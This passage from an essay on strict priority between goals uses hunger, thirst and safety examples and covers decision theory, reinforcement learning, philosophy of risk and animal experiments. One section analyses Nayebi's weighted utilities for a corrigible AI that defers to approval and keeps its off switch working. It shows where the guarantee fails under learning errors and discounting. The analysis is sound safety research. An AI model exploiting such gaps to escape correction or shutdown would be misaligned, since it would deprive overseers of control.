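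"No single number" here means no single real number. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) proves a mirror image of this result for infinitely good outcomes, where even the slightest chance of one beats any ordinary outcome. One of its examples is Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs every earthly good. It also shows that a single utility is enough if it can be a hyperreal number, a system that adds infinite and infinitely small numbers to the reals. The woman could give the train a utility of −I, where I is infinite. A thousandth of I is still infinite, so no number of bakeries makes up for it. In effect, this is a weighted sum with an infinite weight on safety. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable ordering* finds a large family of very simple utility functions of this kind for two continuously varying goods.

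### Priorities over a whole walk

A walk is a series of events, and she may collect something good or run a risk at each one. To extend Hausner's theorem to such series, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness. An event must either leave her ranking of everything that could follow unchanged, or make all possible sequels equally good, as death would. The utility of a series is then

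u(event, then the rest) = r(event) + Γ(event) × u(the rest),

where r is a list of rewards and Γ is a table of multipliers that does the job of a discount factor.

In the safety case, the first entry is the probability of disaster still to come, again with a minus sign. The second entry is the reward from the present event times the probability of surviving the rest of the walk, plus the discounted second entry for the rest. Suppose she eats a lunch worth 5, makes a crossing with a 10 per cent risk of death, and then reaches a supper worth 20. Without discounting, the pair is (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 20) = (−0.1, 22.5). The lunch counts for only nine tenths of its value, although she is certain to eat it, because under the axioms every walk that ends in disaster is equally bad, however pleasant it was beforehand.

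Hunger seems to violate memorylessness, because one meal makes the next less welcome. As with single rewards, the fix is to include the food deficit in the description of each meal, so that eating when 6 units short and eating when 3 units short count as different events.

Strict priorities allow simpler plans than constraints do. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in any finite environment, an agent with strict priorities has a best policy that picks one definite action in each state and is best from every starting point. An agent with a single reward also has such a policy. An agent that maximises one reward subject to a limit on another may not have one. It may have to choose at random, as when the woman had to mix evenings of bread and water, and its best policy may depend on where it starts. Suppose the woman accepts a total risk of 1 per cent on each walk, and comes to a fork where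 a short cut adds 1 per cent. She can take the short cut if she arrived by a safe road, but not if she arrived over a crossing that already carried a 1 per cent risk, so no single rule for the fork suits both walks. If she put safety strictly first, she would take the safer branch on either walk.

A limit on an expected total violates both the independence and continuity axioms, whereas strict priority violates only continuity. This accounts for their difference in planning, where good behaviour apparently depends on independence. However, the proof doesn't cover the safety case. It assumes that every entry on the list discounts the future at least slightly, but the entry for disaster doesn't, because a fatal accident in an hour counts as much as one now. For a walk with a fixed number of steps, working backwards from the last step avoids this problem.

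### How large a weight has to be

Weights can reproduce strict priority when the higher goal is measured in steps. Suppose the woman counts whole glasses of water for thirst and scores food from 0 to 100 for hunger. A weight of 101 on water is then enough to keep thirst first. Three glasses and no food come to 303, while two glasses and the best possible dinner come to 302. A weight of 100 would make the two options equal, and a weight of 99 would put the dinner first.

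If the lower goal has a range of R and the smallest possible difference on the higher goal is d, the weight on the higher goal must exceed R/d so that one step on the higher goal is worth more than the entire range of the lower one.

| Smallest difference on the higher goal | Range of the lower goal | The weight must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 glass | 100 | 100 |
| A probability of 0.001 | 100 | 100,000 |
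| A probability of 0.000001 | 100 | 100,000,000 |
| None | 100 | No weight is enough |

In the last case, no weight gives safety strict priority. Even with a weight of a billion on her probability of getting home safely, she would accept an extra risk of less than one in ten million for a gain of 100 points.

Even when only whole glasses are on offer, the weight of 101 reproduces her ranking of sure outcomes but not of gambles. Suppose one option is a guaranteed glass and no food, and the other is the best dinner guaranteed plus a 99 per cent chance of one glass. Strict priority on expected scores favours the first option, but the weighted sum favours the second, scoring it 99.99 + 100 = 199.99 against 101.

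The weights grow quickly as goals are added. Three goals, each scored in whole numbers from 0 to 100, need weights such as 10,201, 101 and 1, the place values in base 101. With eight goals, the totals exceed the range in which ordinary computer arithmetic keeps every whole number distinct, and rounding begins to erase differences in the lowest goal. Yes-or-no criteria need much smaller weights. If she asks in order whether a place has water, has food, has her friend there and is on her way home, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as the questions. Mandler shows that n levels of preference need only log₂ n such criteria, rounded up, so four questions are enough to rank ten destinations.

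In a finite environment, a single weighted reward can pick out the best policy under strict priority, even if it can't rank every option correctly. The agent has finitely many policies that pick one action in each state, so there is a smallest non-zero difference between them on the higher goal. A large enough weight on that goal will therefore select the same policy as strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues say that simpler, single rewards may suffice for a task in a known and fixed environment, and they concede that goals nobody will trade off may be uncommon in practice. But the weight required depends on the smallest difference, which a designer doesn't know without knowing the environment.

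### How large a penalty has to be

The same arithmetic applies to a constraint written as a penalty. The woman's original weights of 3, 2 and 1 on scores from 0 to 10 produce totals between 0 and 60, so a flat penalty of just over 60 for falling below the minimum thirst score always outweighs everything else. If she wants to avoid even a 0.001 chance of falling below it, the penalty must rise to about 60,000. A penalty proportional to the shortfall has the same problem even when outcomes are certain. It would have to be about 6,000 per point to deter a shortfall of 0.01 as firmly as the flat penalty does.

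Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways of planning a route past a dangerous area: set a limit on the risk, add a penalty for risk to the length of the route, or minimise risk first and length second. In their drawing, the penalty produces a shorter route through the danger, while strict priority produces one that goes all the way round. A limit can produce either route, depending on where the designer sets it. A limit of zero gives the same result as strict priority if a risk-free route exists. If every route is risky, a zero limit rules them all out, while strict priority still yields the least dangerous one.

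A bigger penalty might also have produced the detour, so the drawing doesn't show that penalties must fail. Whether a penalty can rule out all risk depends on how much she can gain per unit of risk. If walking nearer the edge of a cliff adds a risk r of falling and saves effort worth 200r, any weight above 200 on the risk keeps her away from the edge entirely. If the saving is instead 10√r, the first tiny bit of risk saves the most, and her best choice with a weight of W is r = 25/W². She accepts a risk of 1 in 40,000 at a weight of 1,000 and 1 in 4 million at 10,000, and no finite weight brings the risk to zero.

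### Learning agents with ranked rewards

A learning agent can follow the ranking directly, without fixed weights. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that keep a separate estimate of each action's long-run value for each reward. In each state, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the highest estimate for the first reward and keeps every action that comes within a small tolerance of it.
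2. Among these, it keeps the actions within the same tolerance of the best estimate for the second reward, and so on down the list.
3. It picks at random from whatever remains.

The agent occasionally tries a random action instead, but does so less often over time. One version of the agent estimates the future value of a lower-priority reward by counting only the actions that would pass the tests for higher-priority rewards. Otherwise, it might head for the bakery expecting a large meal that its thirst would make it skip.

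The agent needs a tolerance because estimates from experience are almost never exactly equal. If two equally good fountains have estimated values of 9.01 and 8.99, an agent with no tolerance always goes to the first, and the fruit stall beside the second never affects its choice. With a tolerance of 0.05, it treats the fountains as tied and chooses between them based on hunger. But if the first fountain really is better by 0.03, the agent still treats them as tied and gives up the extra water for fruit.

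The proof that the agent ends up with the right policy therefore requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions. (As printed, the condition also rules out exact ties, so the lower rewards would never affect the choice. Presumably it is meant to cover only actions whose values differ.) The same kind of difference sets the size of a weight, and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that in general nobody can know it beforehand. The paper's weaker guarantee, which holds for any tolerance τ, is that the agent eventually falls short of the ideal by at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the two most important rewards, where γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, that limit is 0.5.

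A second family of algorithms adjusts the policy itself. The agent improves on the first reward, then more slowly on the second, as long as the first doesn't fall noticeably below the level it has reached. If it does, the algorithm raises the weight on the first reward until the level recovers. At each step the agent follows a weighted sum, but the weights change as it learns. A designer who uses a constraint has to specify in advance how much safety to demand, whereas here the agent discovers how much is attainable. Both families guarantee safe behaviour only at the end of learning, not during it.

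### Ranked utilities for a corrigible agent

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes the opposite approach and fixes the weights in advance. Nayebi wants AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown by people. In the simplest version, an assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. Five utilities score what it does. The weights below are the smallest whole numbers that satisfy Nayebi's conditions when task scores run from −1 to 1 and the task has a weight of 1.

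| Utility | Scores | Weight if the smallest impact penalty is 0.1 | Weight if it is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching off | 34 | 3,004 |
| Keeping the off switch working | From −1 to 0 | 23 | 2,003 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 22 | 2,002 |
| Low impact | From −1 to 0 | 21 | 2,001 |
| The task | From −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

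Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with gaps between the weights. The weight on low impact must again exceed R/d, where R is the range of the task scores, here 2, and d is the size of the smallest non-zero impact penalty. The paper describes d using the smallest negative value, but the proof only works with the negative value closest to zero. Deference and truthfulness are easier to protect because their scores can only be −1 or 1.

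With these gaps, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and pursues the task only within those limits. But the weights don't reproduce strict priority further down the ranking. Suppose the assistant acts without approval in two cases, and in the second it also makes the off switch 1 per cent less likely to work and gains a full point on the task. The first set of weights gives the second case a higher total, because the damage to the switch subtracts 0.23 and the task adds 1. Strict priority would rank the first case higher. The theorem still holds because the best policy always waits, which leaves the switch alone.

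Nayebi also argues that no single reward can secure corrigibility in every environment where an agent can tamper with its rewards or profit from catastrophes. But the five weighted utilities also add up to a single number. The protection in this design comes from what the utilities score, the size of the gaps between their weights, and the absence of any tampering action in the game, not from comparing the utilities in order of priority.

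The gaps also have to be wide enough to allow for errors, since a real system would have to learn the five scores. Nayebi's bound on the chance of failure falls as the gaps widen and rises with the error in the weighted total. A larger weight widens a gap, but it also magnifies any error in the score it multiplies. Suppose each score may be off by 0.001 and the smallest impact penalty is 0.1. With the weights in the table, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Better-chosen weights lower the bound, but no weights, however large, bring it below about 24 per cent. The true failure rate could be much lower.

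Over many rounds, an unsafe act now can lead to higher rewards later. The guarantee therefore requires each safety margin, the smallest amount by which a violation lowers the weighted total, to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the five weights and γ is the discount factor. Adding 1 to the weight on deference widens its margin by 2 but raises this threshold by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2 once γ reaches one half. Nayebi acknowledges this problem and suggests clipping the rewards, which limits how much later rounds can matter. The requirement is harder to meet for low impact, because its margin is always smaller than its weight, while the other conditions make M more than four and a half times that weight. Without clipping, the guarantee can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, so that each round counts for less than a tenth as much as the one before. Designers of learning agents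 usually set γ at 0.9 or higher.

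## How strict priority behaves under risk and near-ties

Under strict priority, a lower goal affects a choice only when the options tie on every higher goal. If a higher goal is a drive that keeps renewing itself, such a tie may never occur.

### An animal that never drinks

Suppose an animal puts food strictly above water and has plenty of both within reach. Its food and water deficits each grow by 0.1 units a minute, and once a minute it can either eat or drink, which removes up to 1 unit of the corresponding deficit. It is 0.1 units short of food at every choice, so it always eats. After ten hours it is 60 units short of water, although alternating between eating and drinking would have kept both deficits from going above 0.2.

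The animal has time to both eat and drink. But a minute spent drinking would leave a food deficit of 0.1 in place for one more minute, and under strict priority no degree of thirst makes up for that. Planning ahead helps only a little. The animal may drink enough to stay alive, but only so that it can keep eating. Thirst that was miserable but not life-threatening would still not justify any delay in eating.

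A better fix is to change the higher goal from getting as much food as possible to getting enough food. If any food deficit below 0.5 counts as zero, the animal eats every fifth minute and drinks in the other four. But this works only if the animal can be sure of getting enough. If a predator might interrupt its next meal, another mouthful now always makes a shortage slightly less likely, so the animal goes back to eating every minute.

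### Every act carries some risk

Philosophers have mostly studied this difficulty in moral rules rather than drives. In 2006 Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that absolute moral prohibitions don't work under uncertainty. They asked whether someone may kill a skier who is about to cause several deaths if they don't know whether he intends to. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the argument to every view on which some reasons outweigh any quantity of others. He includes reasons of self-interest, such as the preference for intellectual over bodily pleasures usually attributed to John Stuart Mill, so the argument also applies to a person who ranks her own drives.

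Everyone who holds a strict priority view agrees that no gain to a lower goal justifies a certain loss to a higher one. They disagree about acts that would do a lot for the lower goal but might damage the higher one.

Suppose no such risk is acceptable, and the woman on her walk puts safety first. Her chance of a fatal accident is 3.1 in a million on the way to the bakery, 3.0 on the way to the fountain and 3.2 on the way to the friend's house. She goes to the fountain, however hungry she is and however badly her friend needs her. Her other drives would affect her choice only if two destinations tied exactly for the lowest risk, which hardly ever happens. Hausner's lists of utilities give the same result, because any difference in probability changes an expected value.

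Huemer points out that any action might break a promise the person has forgotten making, so someone who may never risk breaking a promise may not do anything. In his other example, someone who ranks great art above any improvement to lives that are barely worth living would have to give all her money to art schools, since almost any pupil has some chance of producing a masterpiece.

If the priority instead applies only to losses that are certain, it never applies, because no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece and no shortcut is certain to kill. The remaining option is a probability threshold, with strict priority above it and ordinary trade-offs below it.

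### Small risks that add up

Suppose the woman ignores any risk below 5 per cent. A short cut to the bakery carries a 3 per cent risk of a fatal accident, and a short cut home carries another 3 per cent. If the risks are independent, her chance of surviving both is 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409, so the combined risk is 5.91 per cent. She may take both short cuts if she judges each risk separately, but not if she judges the combined risk.

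Huemer objects that two acts can't be wrong together if each is right whether or not the other is done. This condition excludes acts that change each other's effects. If cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, each cut is right only if the other wire is left uncut. The two shortcuts don't affect each other in this way, so the principle applies to them.

The same thing happens in reverse when the higher goal is something to achieve. Suppose a donor has $20,000, and two artists each need $10,000 to go on working. Each has a 3 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece, and chances below 5 per cent don't count. Either gift judged on its own is a mistake, since the money would do more good for the poor. But the donor ought to make both gifts if they are judged together, because their combined chance of producing a masterpiece is above 5 per cent.

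One response is to apply the threshold to all of a person's acts combined rather than to each one. Huemer replies that even a cautious policy breaks the limit if someone repeats it often enough. If each walk carries a thousandth of the permitted 5 per cent risk, the combined risk exceeds the limit on the 1,026th walk, after less than three years of daily walks. Under the same rule, one jury might be allowed to convict at 95 per cent certainty, while another would need 99 per cent because it had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent.

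Another response limits the risk to each individual. Huemer tests it with a soldier who can end a just war in several ways, all of which would save far more lives than they cost. With a limit of 10 per cent, the soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. But he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10 per cent. This response wouldn't help with one person's drives anyway, since all the risks fall on that person.

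Huemer's own solution is to give the higher goal a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability of a loss. Suppose a fatal accident counts as a loss of a million points for the woman. The expected losses on her three routes are then 3.1, 3.0 and 3.2 points, and with the original totals of 28, 18 and 21 she goes to the bakery. The lower goals count again and small risks add up without paradox, but she no longer has a strict priority, because a large enough gain in the lower goals could outweigh any loss to the higher one.

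### Leaving out improbable outcomes

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk if their defenders make better use of decision theory. Part of the trouble comes from giving the higher goal an infinite value. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, has a doctor choose between three drugs that carry a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a 0.000001 per cent risk of killing the patient. If a death counts as minus infinity, so does any chance of one, and the doctor may pick any of the drugs. Lists of finite utilities favour the third drug, as they should. (Hyperreal numbers also avoid the tie, because a fifth of an infinite hyperreal is larger than a hundredth of it.)

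Ranking options by lists of values still leaves the lower goals with no effect on the choice. Lee-Stronach's thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), describes an official who puts public safety strictly above passengers' enjoyment and is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. The pairs below give safety first and enjoyment second.

| Choice | If pedestrians are careless | If pedestrians are careful | Chance that they are careless | Expected pair |
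|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | (−1,000, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.1% | (−1, 1) |
| Keep the limit | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | 45% | (−0.9, −1) |

Strict priority keeps the limit where it is, although raising it would almost certainly make pedestrians careful.

Lee-Stronach proposes leaving out any possibility much less probable than the most likely one and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the cut-off is odds of 1 to 99, the 0.1 per cent chance of carelessness is left out. Raising the limit then scores (0, 1) and ranks first.

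The official should use whichever cut-off would do most for public safety as a general policy, given limited time, information and skill, so the cut-off isn't meant to be arbitrary or fixed. An official who investigated every conspiracy theory would protect people less well. Similarly, if the woman stopped at every kerb to compare tiny differences in risk, she would still be on the road after dark.

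Someone with a strict priority can accept this reason for ignoring small risks, because it appeals only to the higher goal. But it depends on the agent's limitations. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that an agent who could handle tiny probabilities without effort would have no reason to leave them out, so the original problem would return.

Lee-Stronach also argues that the combination problem comes from thresholds in general rather than from priorities, and that it disappears once someone specifies the possibilities precisely. In the example of the two short cuts, the 5 per cent threshold equals odds of 1 to 19. If the woman treats dying on the way there (3 per cent) and dying on the way back (2.91 per cent) as separate possibilities, their odds relative to surviving the whole trip are about 1 to 31 and 1 to 32. Both are below the threshold, so she ignores them and takes both short cuts. If she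 treats them as one possibility, its odds are about 1 to 16, which is above the threshold, so she has to count it.

Each description gives a consistent answer, but the answers differ. For Lee-Stronach, the choice between them depends on whether the background moral theory is about risks to particular people or the chance that anyone is harmed. A public official can reasonably settle the choice this way. A frightened walker has no such theory to consult, and the risk of being killed matters equally to her whichever short cut it comes from.

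### Leaving out abnormal outcomes

Smith takes this weakness further. Suppose an hour in a quarantine ward carries an 80 per cent chance of infection. The chance of catching the disease in any particular second is only about 0.02 per cent, so someone who ignores risks below 0.1 per cent could ignore the risk in every second, and therefore the entire 80 per cent risk.

His other example is a pile of 10 million pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. The chance of picking a poisoned pill at random is 1 in a million, which is too large to ignore if the threshold is 1 in 5 million. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, so if each one counts as a separate outcome, all ten are ignored. If each harmless pill also counts separately, every outcome is ignored. Lee-Stronach's odds rule prevents this by always keeping the most likely outcome,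 but dividing the other outcomes more finely can still change which of them count.

Smith therefore measures risk in two ways. Probabilities still determine expected values, but an outcome is negligible only if it would be sufficiently abnormal, meaning that it would need a lot of explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal crash on a short trip to the pharmacy, something must have gone wrong, such as a brake failure. Picking a poisoned pill from a mixed pile needs no explanation, and neither does catching a contagious disease in any given second on the ward. So a person may drive to the pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, but may not hand over a pill from the pile, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned.

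Splitting an outcome into more specific ones can't make them all abnormal, because an outcome made up of two alternatives is exactly as abnormal as the more normal one. Finer descriptions can still change some results, but Smith proves that, for any decision, adding detail beyond a certain level no longer changes them.

The either-or rule also removes the combination problem. If a fatal accident on each short cut is abnormal enough to ignore, so is a fatal accident on one or the other. But the same holds for any number of short cuts, so the woman could also ignore the 95 per cent chance of death from taking a hundred of them at 3 per cent each. Smith concedes that a highly probable outcome can count as negligible and finds this troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and his theory permits people to ignore negligible risks but does not require them to.

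Smith's distinction may still describe something real about fear. Defenders of continuity point out that people who would refuse any gamble between death and $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 note, and conclude that these people do accept some risk of death for small sums. Smith replies that the cases differ because being run over would need explaining, while losing a gamble wouldn't. Someone who thinks this way could give strict priority to not gambling with her life and still cross the road without hesitation.

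### When one more patient makes a catastrophe

Other philosophers apply strict priority to catastrophes without setting a threshold for small risks. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious threats. In *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, Bartha and DesRoches (2021) express this principle with pairs of utilities like those for the railway crossing. Their decision-maker minimises the chance of catastrophe and uses ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties.

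They defend this partly on practical grounds. When nobody knows the probabilities and utilities well enough to calculate with them, a simple rule may be the best available guide, even if it isn't exactly right. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, accepts that the rule might do better in practice but argues it has a serious theoretical flaw.

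Suppose a government gives avoiding catastrophe strict priority over economic gain, and counts 1,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. If its advisers agree that there would be at most 999 without a lockdown, a large enough economic gain could justify staying open. But if an unreliable expert then predicts 1,000, and there is any chance that he is right, no economic gain is large enough. Under strict priority, the thousandth patient matters infinitely more than the 999th, though few people would say the difference is that large.

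The natural reply is that "catastrophe" has no sharp boundary, so one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, but this can make the government's choices circular. Each policy in a long series can add one more patient and a large enough gain to be better than the one before. Yet the last policy leads to a definite catastrophe, so the first is better than the last. The government could avoid the circle by refusing to choose either policy when it is unclear whether the gain is enough, but then it can't do anything. Stefánsson argues that Lee-Stronach's threshold and an earlier version of Smith's are precise enough to have a different fault, an extreme response to a tiny difference.

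### Slack and near-ties

The same problem arises even without risk. Slack is how much of a higher goal a priority rule lets the agent give up to serve lower goals. The idea is attractive for drives because even someone who puts thirst first probably wouldn't refuse a good dinner for one more sip of water.

Suppose the woman scores bread at (0, 2), soup at (1, 1) and water at (2, 0), with thirst first and hunger second, and allows a slack of 1. When two options differ by more than 1 on thirst, the better one for thirst wins. Otherwise hunger decides. Taking the options in pairs:

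- Bread and soup differ by 1 on thirst, so hunger decides and she chooses bread.
- Soup and water also differ by 1, so hunger decides and she chooses soup.
- Water and bread differ by 2, so thirst decides and she chooses water.

She prefers bread to soup, soup to water, and water to bread. As with the vouchers, she could pay a penny for each swap and end up where she began, with less money. A smaller slack doesn't prevent this, because with a slack of 0.1, thirst scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same circle. Amos Tversky designed experiments to find circles like this in people's choices.

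A threshold for ignoring small risks is a form of slack on safety, so it raises the combination problem again. In the thirst example, giving up 1 point is acceptable, and so is giving up 1 more, but giving up 2 at once is not.

Agents that learn from ranked rewards measure their tolerance, a form of slack, from the best available score instead of between pairs of options. With all three options available, the best thirst score is 2, so soup and water remain within the slack and the woman chooses soup. If the water runs out, the best thirst score falls to 1, which brings bread within the slack, and she switches to it. Losing the best option for thirst, her most important drive, leads her to choose the one that does nothing for it.

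No ranking of the three options can produce this behaviour, whether it scores them with one number or compares them by a list of priorities. Any ranking that puts soup first among all three also puts it above bread when only those two are left. Filtering avoids the circle only while she can see the whole menu. If someone offers her two options at a time, she makes the same three choices as before and could again lose pennies.

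Two other versions do give a consistent ranking. She can set a fixed minimum thirst score of 1, count any higher score as 1, and let hunger decide among the options that reach the minimum. Or she can sort thirst scores into fixed bands, treating scores below 2 as tied and scores of 2 or more as better.

| Options on offer | Filtering from the best available | Fixed minimum of 1 | Fixed bands |
|---|---|---|---|
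| Bread and soup | Bread | Soup | Bread |
| Soup and water | Soup | Soup | Water |
| Water and bread | Water | Water | Water |
| All three | Soup | Soup | Water |

The fixed minimum ranks soup above water and water above bread, and it also saves the animal that never drank. The bands rank water above bread and bread above soup. In both versions, though, a tiny difference in thirst score can be decisive. With the bands, a score of 1.99 counts for no more than 0, while a score of 2.00 outranks any amount of food. With the fixed minimum, a score of 0.99 with any amount of food loses to a score of 1. Stefánsson finds the same fault in thresholds for catastrophe.

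### What is left of strict priority

Putting thirst strictly first requires either a sharp edge or circular preferences. Suppose some gain in food can always make up for one sip less water, however much food and water the woman already has. She trades away one sip at a time for more food until the water is gone. If her preferences are consistent, she must prefer where she ends to where she began, so enough food has made up for all the water. To keep thirst first and her preferences consistent, she needs a point at which no amount of food can make up for losing the next sip.

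With unlimited amounts of food, that point has to be an edge. But bodily drives satiate, so she can reach it another way. Suppose a glass of water has the earlier weight of 101 and food is worth at most 100. Giving up a tenth of a glass loses her 10.1 points, which a modest improvement in her dinner can make up for. Nine such losses total 90.9 points, but ten total 101, more than food can ever supply. She will therefore give up sips for food but never a whole glass, and an ordinary weighted sum produces this behavior without an edge or circle.

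Lee-Stronach develops a similar idea for charity. Saving a life is worth 10, while the value of curing headaches approaches 10 as more are cured but never reaches it. A donation with a 1 per cent chance of saving a life is worth 0.1, so a donation that cures enough headaches to be worth about 5 is better. The best use of the next donation, however, depends on whether the headaches already cured still count. If they do, curing more adds only about 0.001, which is less than 0.1, so the donor should try to save a life. If the count starts again, the donor should cure more headaches. Smith also objects that on this view one person's headache matters less because other people have been cured.

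Both difficulties are milder for drives. A second dinner is worth less than the first to someone who has just eaten, and food regains its value when hunger returns. For motives that don't satiate, such as a desire for money or a concern for large numbers of people, the ceiling is harder to justify.

If ordinary gains are capped, a finite weight on safety also behaves much like a strict priority. If a fatal accident subtracts a million points from the woman's total, no evening can justify an extra risk above 6 in 100,000, because her weighted totals never exceed 60. Below that level, her hunger and her friend can affect where she goes.

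So a consistent agent can keep one central feature of strict priority: no available gain on a lower goal outweighs a large loss on a higher one, so a serious threat to the higher goal still overrides everything else. But if lower goals are to matter in ordinary life, the higher goal can't decide every choice in which the options differ only slightly on it. Giving up that precedence also weakens the higher goal's protection over time. If the woman accepts a risk of 3 in a million on each of 20,000 evenings, her total risk is nearly 6 per cent, far more than she would accept on any single evening. Strict priority would keep that total as low as possible, but she would have to choose where to go every evening by danger alone.

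## Whether people and animals put some needs strictly first

Steven Byrnes, who writes about how the brain produces motivation, thinks it would be odd for one desire always to outrank another. People sometimes choose food over water and sometimes water over food, depending on the state of their bodies and how much of each they can get. Byrnes thinks kindness and thirst compete in the same way. A thirsty person won't stab a friend to take his drink, which she would do if thirst came strictly first. But she might if she were desperate enough.

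Byrnes was replying to a reader who had suggested that desires such as food and safety outrank honesty and care for people outside the family. The reader said he hadn't meant a strict ranking, but that depriving someone of air or water might drive her to stab a friend, while depriving her of fun or of chances to show gratitude probably wouldn't. Some drives seem to have a higher maximum strength than others.

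Byrnes found this plausible but largely irrelevant, because a choice depends on how strong the drives are at that moment, not on how strong they could become. He also doubted that the need for air peaks higher than every other drive in everyone. Some people don't betray their friends even when torture leaves them fighting for breath, and others do things for social reasons that they know will kill them.

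Byrnes says that if Alice helps a friend instead of relieving her mild hunger, her desire to help was the stronger one just then. This risks being circular. If her choice is the only evidence of that strength, no choice could count against his view, and it would explain as little as the sharpshooter function. Everyday observation doesn't settle the matter either. As an example of a weak desire, Byrnes says he likes to put his legs up when he sits down but wouldn't cross a room to fetch a footstool. A desire with a tiny weight would affect what he does only when acting on it takes almost no effort, but so would one at the bottom of a strict ranking. Telling them apart requires measuring the drives separately from the choice.

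### Cold, pain and a video game

The physiologist Michel Cabanac asked people how pleasant or unpleasant each side of a conflict was, then observed what they chose. Cabanac (1991) argued that pleasure is a common currency for all motives, and that people act to maximize their total pleasure minus displeasure.

In one experiment, people in swimsuits walked on a treadmill in a climate-controlled room. They rated the temperature and the exercise separately at 25 combinations of slope and temperature, from level to a 24 per cent slope and from 25°C down to 5°C. In other sessions, Cabanac fixed the slope and let them choose the temperature, or fixed the temperature and let them choose the slope. They chose colder rooms for steeper slopes and steeper slopes in colder rooms, and their choices fell where the two ratings had the best total. If avoiding fatigue had come strictly first, they would have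 kept the treadmill level at every temperature. (Climbing also warms the body, so a steep slope had a benefit as well as a cost.)

A later experiment set discomfort against a pleasure that serves no bodily need. Twelve people played a video game for an hour and rated their enjoyment every five minutes. In a separate session, they rated their comfort as the room cooled from 25°C to 7°C. Finally, they played while the room cooled and could leave at any time. If people add pleasures and displeasures, each should leave when the unpleasantness of the cold cancels out the pleasure of the game. Cabanac calculated that moment from the earlier ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual stays was about 0.98, and people typically left about five minutes after the predicted time. Stays ranged from about 11 to 74 minutes.

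This is a striking result for a theory with so little room for adjustment, but the group was small, and the correlation doesn't prove that people were adding the pleasure of the game to the discomfort of the cold. They may differ so much in their sensitivity to cold that much the same pattern would appear if each person left at a personal limit, however good the game. A better test would have the same people play a dull game and an exciting one, to see whether they stayed longer for the second.

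In *Money versus pain*, Cabanac (1986) paid ten men at varying rates to sit against a wall without a seat, which began to hurt their thighs after about 15 seconds on average. The pay for each 20 seconds ranged from 0.2 to about 7.8 francs over five sessions, with each rate two and a half times the one below it. Each step up in rate added about the same amount to the time a man held out, so each extra franc added less time as the pay rose. Neither avoiding pain nor earning money came strictly first for these men. If avoiding pain had, they would have stood up at the first twinge whatever the pay, and if money had, they would have stayed until their legs gave way even at the lowest rate.

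Rats make similar exchanges. Cabanac and a colleague trained rats to eat during the same two hours every day, with ordinary food always available in a warm shelter. Once a week, they put much tastier food 16 metres away in moving air at −15°C. The rats ran out for short meals and hurried back to warm up. They ate up to half the day's food in the cold, although some got frostbite on their ears and tails. When the food outside was less tasty, they went out only once or twice and stayed out for less time. A rat that put warmth strictly first would never have left the shelter, since it could eat there.

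Some animals appear to rank their needs. Cabanac mentions studies in which pigs preferred eating to regulating their temperature, steers preferred the reverse, and sheep preferred drinking to eating. But a preference under one set of conditions doesn't show what the same animal would do with a smaller meal or in worse weather.

Participants in all these experiments could end the discomfort at any time. The same is true of much of the newer work, such as *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, in which people choose between hard thinking and pain. These studies are good evidence that ordinary needs trade off against one another, but they provide little evidence about drives at their most extreme.

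### Hungry mice

Agouti-related peptide (AgRP) neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, become active when a mouse is short of food. Experimenters can make a well-fed mouse behave as though it were starving by switching these neurons on with light.

Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-Driven Motivational State Competition*, used this method and ordinary fasting to set hunger against other drives. Medical Xpress' *Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear* (2016) describes the tests. Thirsty mice that had also gone 24 hours without food ate more and drank less than mice that were only thirsty. When there was food in the exposed centre of an arena, or in a chamber that smelled of fox, hungry mice spent more time there, while well-fed mice kept to the safe places. Mice that had been living alone chose a chamber with food over one with another mouse when they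 were hungry, and the other mouse when they weren't. Michael Krashes's research team concluded that hunger may be at the top of the hierarchy of motives.

The reversal between hungry and well-fed mice might seem to refute a strict ranking, but it doesn't. Suppose a mouse puts food strictly first and any hunger below a certain level counts as none. Once it has eaten enough, food no longer makes a difference and the mouse looks for company, exactly as these mice did. Burnett and colleagues also found that hunger often suppressed other drives only when food was available. This too is roughly what strict priority predicts, because where there is nothing to eat, all of the mouse's options are equally bad for its hunger. (Only roughly, because under strict priority the slightest chance of finding food elsewhere should keep the mouse searching.)

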